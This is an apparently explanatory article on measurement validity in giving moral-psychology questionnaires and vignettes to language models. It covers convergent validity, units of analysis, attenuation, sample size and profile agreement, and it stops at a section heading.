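# Do Different Tests of Morality Agree When Given to Language Models?

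## Which tests are given to models, and what would it mean for them to agree?

Moral psychologists study people's moral views largely through standard tests. A person might rate how much loyalty matters to her or how wrong it is to cheat in an exam, or judge whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. A scoring rule then turns her answers into numbers. In the past few years, researchers have started giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting one word or fragment of a word at a time. The model is given a question with a list of permitted answers and picks one, and the researcher scores the result much as for a person. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider practice, which also covers personality, values and reasoning.

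We might conclude from a score on a moral test that a model puts great weight on preventing harm, or that it leans towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. That conclusion is better supported if a different test points to it too. If two tests measure the same quality, a model that scores high on one should score high on the other. If it doesn't, one of the tests is flawed or there was no single quality to measure. Psychologists worked out how to think about this for human subjects in the 1950s, and most of their vocabulary applies to models too.

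### Validity, with a houseful of feverish children

Suppose several siblings are ill and their parents want to know who has the worst fever. Nobody can see body temperature, so the parents have to rely on an ear thermometer, a mouth thermometer, or a hand on the forehead.

Temperature is the *construct* here, the unobserved quality that the parents want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a psychological construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For language models, Ye and colleagues use the term to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a mental state produces it. An *instrument* is a standard means of measuring a construct. In psychology, it is usually a test with fixed items, fixed response options and a scoring rule.

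*Reliability* is how consistently a score repeats when nothing relevant has changed. The parents can check it by using the ear thermometer twice on the same child within a minute. *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, as when the ear and mouth thermometers put the children in the same order. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same construct do. The ear readings should follow the mouth readings more closely than they follow the children's heights. If the tallest child always had the highest reading, the parents would have reason to distrust the thermometer.

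If one of the children has a lot of wax in his ears, every ear thermometer in the house will read low for him. Two ear thermometers will agree about him, and both will be wrong. Psychologists call this *method variance*, meaning differences in scores that come from the form of a test and not from the construct it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore insist on independent methods. They put reliability and validity at opposite ends of a single continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two ear thermometers falls near the reliability end, however well they agree.

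Method variance can be very large. Campbell and Fiske re-examined data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on traits such as courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Who measured a trait, and how, mattered far more than which trait they meant to measure. Someone who saw only the .74 might have taken it as evidence that courteous children also tend to be honest.

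A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other qualities. The same paper discusses a 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test, in which three subtests correlated with one another at .23, .30 and .31. Their correlations with subtests of mental alertness ranged from .29 to .48. The social intelligence subtests were thus related at least as strongly to a different test as to each other, which undermined the case for social intelligence as a separate quality. Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to catch both kinds of failure. It is a table of the correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods.

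Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of one construct disagree, the low correlation alone can't show whether the fault is in one test, in the other, or in how the researcher has formulated the construct. They too use temperature as an example. The idea began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others, and people first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. Then they found that different observers got the same readings from it, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By that point, when hand and thermometer disagreed, people believed the thermometer. Moral psychology has nothing like the kinetic theory, so disagreements between its tests are harder to settle.

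They also note an exception to the rule that two tests of one construct should correlate, which is when a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. For example, a respondent might habitually choose the highest number on any scale. On a utilitarianism questionnaire where the highest number means strong agreement, this respondent would look like a committed utilitarian. If a second test describes a man pushing a stranger to his death to save five others, and the highest number means "extremely wrong", the same respondent would look like a firm opponent of utilitarianism. A low correlation between the two tests might then be due mostly to this habit rather than to moral views.

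Reliability sets a limit as well. If two tests have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, then even a perfect relation between the underlying constructs should show up as a correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{r_1 \times r_2}$$

between the scores. With reliabilities of .61 and .80 that ceiling is about .70. The first of those figures is realistic for a moral test. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study that used a Polish version of one of the questionnaires below, found an internal consistency of .61 for its care items and .56 for its fairness items. (Internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, is the degree to which the items of one scale go up and down together.) A disappointing correlation between two moral tests may therefore come in part from noise in each of them.

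### The moral foundations instruments

Several of the tests researchers most often give to models come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. The theory holds that all human moralities build on a few intuitive concerns. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists five: care for those who suffer, fairness in dealings between people, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and sanctity (a concern with pollution and degradation, which many authors call purity). The theory describes these concerns without ranking them or saying that anyone ought to hold them.

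*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) argues for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) on the ground that existing tests of moral competence covered only empathy and justice. The form itself, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, are to their judgements of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the judgement part, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that children all need to learn respect for authority, on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each foundation has three items in each part, and its score is the sum of all six, from 0 to 30. According to the form, politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for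 fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

Two further items are not scored and are included to detect people who are not reading. One is whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong, and the other is whether it is better to do good than to do bad.

Not all studies score the MFQ the same way. The Polish study used a 1-to-6 response scale and averaged the answers instead of adding them. This doesn't change how respondents rank, but comparing raw scores from two papers can easily lead to mistakes.

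The two parts contrast abstract principle with particular judgement less sharply than they seem to. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that the statements in the judgement part, which its designers intended to be specific to a context, are mostly general. Even so, the change of format affects people's answers, so there is method variance within a single questionnaire completed in one sitting. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed MFQ answers from 464,229 people in five samples and found that their statistical model fitted much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance items and judgement items.

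*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MFQ-2, a revision meant to fix two problems with the original questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most participants in psychology experiments.) The original's scales often fell below .70, the conventional minimum for internal consistency, especially outside the West. Its fairness scale also combined two ideas that people can hold separately: equality, which calls for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which calls for rewards in line with effort or merit. A person may want pay to follow merit and also want less inequality, so the two are not opposites. The MFQ-2 measures them separately, giving it six foundations. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the team tested 50 candidate items on 3,902 people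 in 19 countries and dropped 14, leaving 36, with reliability estimates between .73 and .95.

The MFQ-2 has no relevance part. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six items. One equality item is, roughly, that the world would be better if everybody earned the same. The revision is recent, and psychologists are still checking it in new languages. In March 2026, Musa, Müller and Hopp published a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people (*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*).

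Both questionnaires depend on people's reports about their own principles, but someone may sincerely rate loyalty as very important and still not mind a disloyal act. The moral foundations vignettes (MFV) test how people judge specific acts. The full set has 132 scenarios of 14 to 17 words, each of which opens with "You see" and describes an act. In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much better-looking than he is. Respondents rate how wrong the act is on a five-point scale from not at all wrong to extremely wrong. A simple way to score a foundation is to average the ratings of its vignettes.

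Each vignette is meant to represent a single foundation. Respondents were asked why each act was wrong, and a vignette was kept only if at least 60% gave the intended reason and fewer than 20% agreed on any other. The vignettes also cover a sixth foundation, liberty, and include as controls some acts that are odd but not immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. A respondent who condemns the control acts is probably condemning everything.

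### Justification, utilitarianism and dilemmas

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is a paper-and-pencil test that James Rest developed in the 1970s. It is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from self-interest, through concern for law and approval, to reasoning from general principles. Respondents read a story about a moral dilemma. In the best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying and he cannot afford the drug that might save her. Respondents mark whether Heinz should steal it, or that they can't decide. They then rate the importance of twelve considerations, such as whether the community's laws will be upheld, on a five-point scale. Finally, they rank the four that matter most.

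The main result, the P-score, is the share of ranking points that go to principled considerations. A respondent's answer about what Heinz should do has no direct effect on it. Two people's P-scores can be identical or very different whether or not they agree about the theft. No other instrument described here separates the score from the respondent's decision in this way.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS) is much shorter, with nine statements that respondents rate for agreement on a seven-point scale (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*). It has two subscales. Impartial beneficence is the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and one of its items concerns whether a person must give up a leg to save a stranger's life if there is no other way. Instrumental harm is the belief that harming someone can be right if it serves a greater good. Researchers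 usually average the items of each subscale separately, which makes sense because a person may think she owes strangers a great deal and also think that nobody may kill one stranger to save five.

Fraser and colleagues also show how an instrument can change when researchers adapt it. They wanted to give the MFQ and the OUS to Delphi, a 2021 system trained to judge short descriptions of actions. Delphi could return only three labels, for good, bad and discretionary. So they wrote ten inputs for each MFQ relevance item and turned each OUS statement into a pair of opposite scenarios. For the item about the leg, a person gives it up in one scenario and refuses in the other. This was sensible, but it removed the MFQ's six-point scale and the OUS's seven-point scale. An instrument includes its response options, so strictly speaking Delphi took a modified version of the OUS. Current chatbots can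 handle a seven-point scale, but rewording an item or trimming the list of answers still changes the instrument.

Dilemmas are the least standardized of the tests. In a *sacrificial dilemma*, harming one person would save several, as when a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a heavy man into its path. Some researchers ask whether the act is permissible, others how acceptable it is on a scale, and others what the respondent would do. The score is generally the share of sacrifices that the respondent endorses, or the average rating. Wording matters a lot, as Fraser and colleagues explain with a case of running people over. A utilitarian and a deontologist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results, will both say that killing four people is worse than killing one, so only asking whether killing the one is acceptable will tell them apart.

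In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that drew millions of participants in the 2010s, respondents choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will hit. The groups differ in size, age, sex, species, social status and whether they are crossing lawfully. From many such choices, researchers estimate how much each feature affects the decision, such as how strongly respondents prefer saving the young over the old. Only the preference for saving more lives bears directly on utilitarianism.

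Batteries of everyday dilemmas use situations that don't involve deaths. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* used 150 short scenarios under headings such as lying, honesty and unfaithfulness. In one, a person decides to lend money to a struggling musician friend. Respondents rated each scenario on thirteen seven-point scales. Only one measured moral appropriateness, while others covered emotional intensity, illegality and familiarity. Sets that researchers write for language models more often present two courses of action and ask the model to pick one. These batteries have no agreed scoring rule and often don't produce a score for a single construct, which makes them hard to compare with a questionnaire.

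The table sorts the instruments by three features. "Content" in the last column means what a respondent values or permits, and "justification" means the kind of reason the respondent finds important.

| Instrument | Abstract or concrete | Self-description, judgement or choice | Content or justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ, relevance part | Abstract | Self-description | Content: five foundations |
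| MFQ, judgement part | Mostly abstract | Judgement of statements | Content: five foundations |
| MFQ-2 | Mostly abstract | Self-description | Content: six foundations |
| MFV | Concrete | Judgement of other people's acts | Content: six foundations |
| DIT | Concrete stories, general considerations | Choice of action, then rating and ranking of reasons | Justification |
| OUS | Mostly abstract | Judgement of statements | Content: two parts of utilitarianism |
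| Sacrificial dilemmas | Concrete | Judgement or choice | Content: harm for a greater good |
| Moral Machine | Concrete | Choice | Content: whose lives to save |
| Everyday dilemmas | Concrete | Judgement or choice | Content, which varies by set |

### Which scores should agree

All of these are tests of morality in a loose sense, but convergent validity only requires agreement between measures of the same construct. The care scores of the MFQ and the MFV should agree, because both are meant to show how seriously a respondent takes the suffering of others. A DIT score and a purity score need not agree, because someone who reasons from general principles might care a lot about purity or not at all. A correlation near zero between the two would not count against either test. The instrumental harm subscale of the OUS should agree with sacrificial dilemmas, since both concern hurting one person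 for the benefit of others. It is much less clear that the impartial beneficence subscale should agree with those dilemmas.

Two tests can use the same name for different things, and fairness is the clearest case. The MFQ's fairness items include the denial of someone's rights and the wrongness of rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. The fairness vignettes are about cheating and free riding. Their developers deliberately left out inequality of race, sex and social structure for fear of measuring politics instead. In the MFQ-2's terms, the MFQ's items lean towards equality and the vignettes towards proportionality, so a respondent could score high on one and middling on the other without being inconsistent. Purity has a milder version of this problem, because the MFQ has items on chastity and on what God would approve of, while every purity vignette contains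 something physically disgusting. Care looks like the best basis for comparing the two tests, because both sets of items deal with cruelty and suffering.

Different constructs can also be related. Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the pattern of relations that theory predicts between a construct and other things. For the MFQ, Atari and colleagues list evidence that people's care scores rise with empathy and their purity scores rise with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. Disgust sensitivity and purity are different things, but a lack of any relation between them would be evidence against the purity scale. Predicted relations can be negative too. One of the MFQ's six care items states that it can never be right to kill a human being, and anyone who strongly agrees with that will find it hard to endorse instrumental harm on the OUS. We should therefore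 expect some negative correlation between care and instrumental harm scores from the wording alone.

Even for just two tests, "agree" can mean two things. *Rank-order agreement* means that both tests rank several models in the same order on one value. For example, if model A scores higher on care than model B, and B higher than C, on the MFQ, they keep that order on the MFV. *Profile agreement* means that both tests rank several values in the same order for one model. For example, if care is model A's highest score and purity its lowest on the MFQ, the same is true on the MFV.

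Studies of a single model can only look for profile agreement, and raw profiles can mislead. Purity is the lowest of the five MFQ scores for the average moderate American. Yet when an online panel with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives rated the vignettes, they judged the purity violations most wrong, at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the loyalty violations least wrong, at 2.0. This difference can arise without people contradicting themselves about purity, because the average rating depends on how bad the acts chosen by the developers are. The purity vignettes include incest and eating a dead pet dog, whereas a typical loyalty vignette has somebody letting down a team or a company in public. A model that gave exactly the average human answers would show the same apparent conflict. To compare profiles, a researcher has to compare each of the model's scores with human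 scores on the same items, and ask whether its purity score is high or low relative to those of people who took that test.

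## Who is the respondent when a language model takes a test?

A person who takes the MFQ and then rates the moral foundations vignettes gets two care scores, say 24 out of 30 on the first and 2.9 out of 4 on the second. One pair of scores isn't enough to show whether the tests agree, because a correlation needs many pairs. Psychologists get them by testing several hundred people, and they rarely have to think about what counts as one respondent. This needs more thought with language models, because a single model can fill in the same form a thousand times and give slightly different answers each time, or answer as a thousand different characters if asked to.

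Researchers can correlate two tests' care scores across repeated runs of one model, across many characters played by one model, or across many different models. They can also take a single model and correlate its scores on the two tests across values such as care and loyalty. These correlations measure different things.

### Runs and personas

A model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Its care score may therefore be 22 in one run and 23 in the next. A positive correlation across runs would mean that when this model scores above its own average on one test, it tends to score above its own average on the other. A person's scores also vary, with mood or tiredness. But two measures can be correlated quite differently within one person over time than across people. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones,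 even though each typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

In many studies, a run isn't even a single sitting of a test. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the MFQ and the OUS, five times in English and five times in Chinese. They sent each item as a separate request, with no memory of the other items. Apart from the date, nothing connects the MFQ and OUS answers labelled "run 3", so the expected correlation between the two tests across such runs is zero, whatever the model's values are.

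When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in context and can influence later ones. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used this to vary the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since superseded. They fixed the answer to the first of 60 personality items and let the model answer the other 59 with that answer in context. Without this step, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many items, even when the temperature was raised. Fixing the first answer creates variation, but correlations based on it may mostly reflect how consistently a model follows an answer that someone else chose.

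Personas are a more common way to create variation. The researcher puts a short character description before each item (one includes "I love to hike") and asks the model to answer as that character, so a hundred descriptions give a hundred rows of data. If the character is a devout grandmother, a capable model will probably give her high purity scores on both the MFQ and the vignettes, because it has learned a great deal about how devout people talk. A high correlation across personas is therefore evidence that the model treats the two tests as similar in meaning and can keep a character consistent between them. The correlation doesn't show how the model answers without a persona. Two models could each show a high correlation across personas even if, without personas, the first model scores higher on one test and the second scores higher on the other.

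A researcher who wants a model to imitate a human sample should examine how well tests agree across simulated people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares the correlations among 68 items in model answers with those in human answers. It also checks whether the models' answers to each item vary as much as people's. But a model could pass both of these tests of imitation without having a stable moral outlook of its own.

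Even when a prompt assigns no persona, it isn't completely clear who is answering. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models under three prompts. One left the respondent's identity open, one asked for the answers of a prototypical human, and one asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in it functions like a human experience. On some items, including ones about empathy and inner speech, the models disagreed far more under the open prompt than when they all imitated a human. Some apparent differences in character between models may therefore come from whether they answer as people.

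Some MFQ items, such as the one about pride in one's country's history, raise the same difficulty. Shao and colleagues asked up to five times for a valid answer to each item and still got none for 27% of loyalty items and 22% of purity items, compared with less than 3.4% of the OUS's instrumental harm items. They averaged whatever valid answers remained, so a typical loyalty score was based on four or five items, and on fewer for the models that declined most often.

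### Models and profiles

When each row is a different model, the correlation measures how closely two tests agree in ranking the models. This fits the original question most directly and is closest to what psychologists do with people. Each model's entry is usually its average over several runs.

The drawback is that this approach needs many models. Nunes and colleagues had only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 when they compared the MFQ with the vignettes in 2024. A correlation computed from two rows is always exactly 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), so an analysis of two models has to use something other than models as its rows.

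When the rows are values, the correlation can be computed from a single model, and it measures profile agreement. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly works within models. It standardizes each model's item scores separately and measures how much of their variation depends on which value an item belongs to. This can establish whether a model treats the items on one value alike, but not whether it cares more about that value than another model does, because standardizing removes any overall difference between the two models.

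### Five invented models

A made-up example shows the difference between runs and models. Suppose five models differ in how much they care about suffering, and both tests detect this. Each model takes both tests five times, and each score includes random noise that is independent of the noise in the other test's score. In each cell below, the first number is the MFQ care score and the second is the average wrongness rating for the care vignettes.

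| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19, 2.1 | 19, 1.9 | 18, 2.0 | 17, 2.1 | 17, 1.9 | 18, 2.0 |
| B | 19, 2.5 | 21, 2.3 | 20, 2.4 | 21, 2.5 | 19, 2.3 | 20, 2.4 |
| C | 22, 2.5 | 21, 2.4 | 23, 2.6 | 23, 2.4 | 21, 2.6 | 22, 2.5 |
| D | 23, 2.8 | 25, 3.0 | 23, 3.0 | 24, 2.9 | 25, 2.8 | 24, 2.9 |
| E | 27, 3.1 | 26, 3.2 | 25, 3.3 | 25, 3.1 | 27, 3.3 | 26, 3.2 |

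The correlation is 0.99 across the five averages but zero across the five runs of any single model. (With real data, five runs could easily give 0.5 or −0.5 by chance, but the correlation would settle near zero over hundreds of runs.) A researcher who had only model C might conclude that the tests are unrelated, even though they agree almost perfectly about which models are most caring.

A third calculation pools all 25 rows and gives 0.92, with all of the relation coming from differences between the models. The figure is correct, but it does not come from 25 respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls treating the rows that way pseudoreplication, and advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis before they collect data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras,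 2026) avoids the problem. Contreras gave each model 300 items about its own habits, thirty times over, and weighted the runs so that each model counted once. His sample size is therefore 25, although he collected more than a quarter of a million answers.

As with the invented models, runs of the same real model differ less than the models differ from one another. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on other runs of nine models, then had it identify which model had produced a new run. Using only the answers, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring the noise in a score, but they can't show whether two tests identify the same models as caring most.

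### Noise and narrow ranges

The ceiling formula from the previous section is a special case of a more general one. Here reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents, with noise making up the rest. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as before,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 \times r_2}$$

Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation." If two constructs correlate at 0.6 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation is about 0.40, which is 0.6 times the square root of 0.5 × 0.9.

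The formula also explains the invented example. Within a single model there are no real differences from run to run, so both reliabilities are zero and so is the expected correlation. Across models, a single run has a reliability of about 0.91 on the MFQ and 0.96 on the vignettes, which lowers the correlation from 0.99 to the 0.92 found in the pooled data. A test's reliability therefore depends on who the respondents are and how much they differ.

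Averaging over runs makes scores more reliable. If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five has 0.83, and the observed correlation in the earlier calculation would rise from 0.40 to 0.52. But averaging only removes noise that changes from run to run. Contreras found that his models' scores were almost perfectly repeatable, with correlations of at least .965 between runs. Yet when he measured the same habits with direct statements and with short multiple-choice scenarios, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (the average correlation was −.07). Correcting for run-to-run noise alone would hardly have changed that figure.

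High internal consistency can also mislead. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and risk-taking. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, ran from .85 to .96 on scales where nearly all items were scored in the same direction, but fell to about zero or below on scales with equal numbers of items scored in each direction. They attribute this to a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. The formula for alpha counts this tendency as real variation between models, so a high alpha does not guarantee that the variation reflects the construct.

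Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. Contreras did this when he compared the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their behaviour. For wordiness, an observed 0.40 became 0.71. The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% interval around the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and scaling it by the same factor puts its upper end above 1, the maximum for a correlation.

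When models are more alike, the measured correlation between tests falls, even if the tests are no noisier than before. Suppose the five invented models were four times closer together, with average MFQ care scores from 21 to 23 instead of 18 to 26. If the noise stayed the same, the reliabilities of a single run would fall to about 0.38 and 0.57. The correlation in the pooled data would drop from 0.92 to 0.46, even though the true scores would be as strongly correlated as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. In the extreme case, every model gives the top answer to every care item, and the correlation is undefined.

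Care is a likely place for scores to bunch together, since developers train most commercial models to be considerate. Shao and colleagues found that their nine models scored, on average, well above the middle of the scale on care and fairness and below it on purity. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that training towards agreeable or socially desirable answers can narrow the range of scores. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much the models differ. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) does report this, giving the share of each scale that the scores cover, how many scores sit at the very top or bottom, and how consistently the models can be ranked.

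### How many models are enough?

Even with perfect tests, a correlation from a few models is a rough estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is Fisher's interval. Correlations near 1 bunch up against their limit, so the method first stretches the scale with

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On the new scale, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of independent respondents. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $z$, and the last step is to convert both ends back into correlations.

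An observed correlation of 0.45 would be respectable for two moral tests. With 17 models, $z$ is 0.485 and its standard error is 0.267, so the interval runs from −0.039 to 1.009 on the $z$ scale, or from −0.04 to 0.77 when converted back to a correlation. The data would be compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one.

| Number of models | 95% interval around r = 0.45 | Smallest r whose interval excludes zero |
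|---|---|---|
| 3 | undefined | undefined |
| 9 | −0.31 to 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 17 | −0.04 to 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.07 to 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.28 |

With three models, calculating the standard error means dividing by zero, so there is no interval. The other rows use realistic numbers of models. Shao and colleagues had nine, Contreras had 25, and Plisiecki and colleagues had 50. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17, with five runs of each. If somebody entered the 85 runs from such a study as separate respondents, the interval around 0.45 would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.61. The relation would look well established, even though the study still had only 17 models.

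Agreement between tests is especially hard to detect when the tests are noisy and the sample is small. If unreliable tests reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.40, a study of 17 models would get an interval that excludes zero only about a third of the time, compared with about four times in five for a study of 50. Failing to find agreement among 17 models is therefore weak evidence that two tests disagree.

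The intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow for typical studies, partly because many researchers correlate the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. Using ranks keeps one extreme model from dominating, but rank correlations are a little less precise. With 17 models, this changes the lower end of the interval by only about a hundredth.

The larger problem is that $n$ should count independent respondents, but models from one family share much of their training. Of the 17 models Jung and colleagues studied, five are versions of Qwen and four are sizes of Gemma 3. If models in a family were exact copies, the 17 would count as about six respondents, and the interval around 0.45 would run from −0.57 to 0.92.

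Models from the same developer vary widely in how similar they are. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most similar pair among their nine models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly different from each other. On the main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues extracted, where scores ran from about −10 to 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5. No standard correction covers such uneven relationships. A practical check is to drop one developer's models at a time and see whether the result holds. When Contreras did this, none of his correlations of 0.20 or more changed sign.

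### The profile that all models share

Profile agreement seems to avoid these problems because it needs only one model. But if nearly all models rate care and fairness high and purity low, almost any model's profile on one questionnaire will resemble its profile on another. It will also resemble other models' profiles, so the agreement is little evidence about that model in particular.

In this invented example, a model takes two questionnaires, both scored from 0 to 30. For simplicity, the average profile over all models is the same on both.

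| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 26 | 26 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| This model, first test | 28 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| This model, second test | 24 | 28 | 14 | 18 | 11 |

The model's two profiles correlate at 0.84, but only because both resemble the average profile. Compared with that average, the model scores high on care and loyalty on the first test and low on both on the second. Subtracting the average leaves +2, −2, +2, −2 and 0 on the first test and −2, +2, −2, +2 and 0 on the second. These differences correlate at −1, so the tests disagree completely about how this model differs from the rest.

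Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, give the idea a formal basis. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, one of them for morality, and split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gave word $i$ on its $k$-th attempt, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ is the effect of the word shared by all models, $\beta_j$ is a model's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything, $\iota_{ij}$ is the effect specific to that model and word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. On average, $\tau_i$ accounted for 32% of the variation and $\iota_{ij}$ for 17%. For a moral questionnaire, we can replace "word" with "value". Subtracting the average profile removes $\mu$ and $\tau_i$, so agreement between two tests must come from $\iota_{ij}$.

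In this equation, a correlation across models on one value is affected by $\beta_j$ but not by $\tau_i$, which is the same for every model. A model that gives high numbers to everything will therefore look caring on both the MFQ and the vignettes. This is a concern for moral tests because Kriegmair and Wulff found that $\beta_j$ was substantial for the morality ratings. A correlation across the values of one profile has the opposite weakness, since it is affected only by $\tau_i$. To guard against both problems, a researcher can subtract the average profile and then each model's own average over all the values. The resulting score measures how much a model favours care over its other values, compared with how much other models do.

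The result depends on whose average the researcher subtracts. Subtracting human averages corrects for some tests containing worse acts than others, which made purity look so different on the MFQ and the vignettes. It also shows how a model compares with people. But if all models score higher than people on care and lower on purity, that shared difference remains and keeps profile agreement inflated. Only subtracting the models' own average removes it. That average has to come from a fair number of models, because with only two, the scores left after subtraction are always equal and opposite. So a researcher needs many models to learn anything about one of them from profile agreement.

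### Individual or population?

These choices reflect a disagreement over what kind of respondent a language model is. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each answer drawn from a different member.

Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual and average its runs, because that is how researchers usually apply such tests. Meyer and colleagues do the same, arguing that a deployed model's default behaviour matters most for its use. They count different sizes of one model as separate respondents, since each is trained separately. Repeated runs of a model give stable results, which supports treating it as one individual. If every run were a draw from a varied population, a model's runs should differ about as much as people do, but they differ far less.

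One argument for treating a model as a population of respondents is that it learned from text by a great many writers and assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. With a suitable description in the prompt, it will answer like a conservative farmer or a radical student, and the polite assistant that appears by default is itself a product of training. On this view, averaging the runs of that one character misses most of what the model can do. Personas also supply the varied sample that factor analysis and similar methods need.

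Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which personas the researcher picked. Sühr and colleagues add that nobody knows how instructions to adopt a persona affect the validity of a personality test, even for people. A psychologist who asked volunteers to fill in the MFQ as somebody else would learn about their ideas of other people, and wouldn't report the scores as the volunteers' own morals.

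The individual view is better for asking whether moral tests agree about models, because the claim under test is that a model that ranks high on one test also ranks high on another. The population view suits claims about simulated people. But treating models as individuals has a drawback, which supporters of this view acknowledge. Human samples come from a population that exists independently of the study, whereas a sample of models is whatever list the researchers put together. Jung and colleagues left out internal consistency and factor analysis for this reason, saying it is unclear what a proper sample of models would look like.

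The choice of models can affect the result. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire. All five were among the 46 open models in the sample; the other ten were proprietary. If higher numbers always mean more concern on two moral scales, a model that always picks the top answer would come first on both, and one that always picks the bottom answer would come last. A few such models could produce a sizable correlation between scales that have nothing else in common.

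## Do the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the moral foundations vignettes agree?

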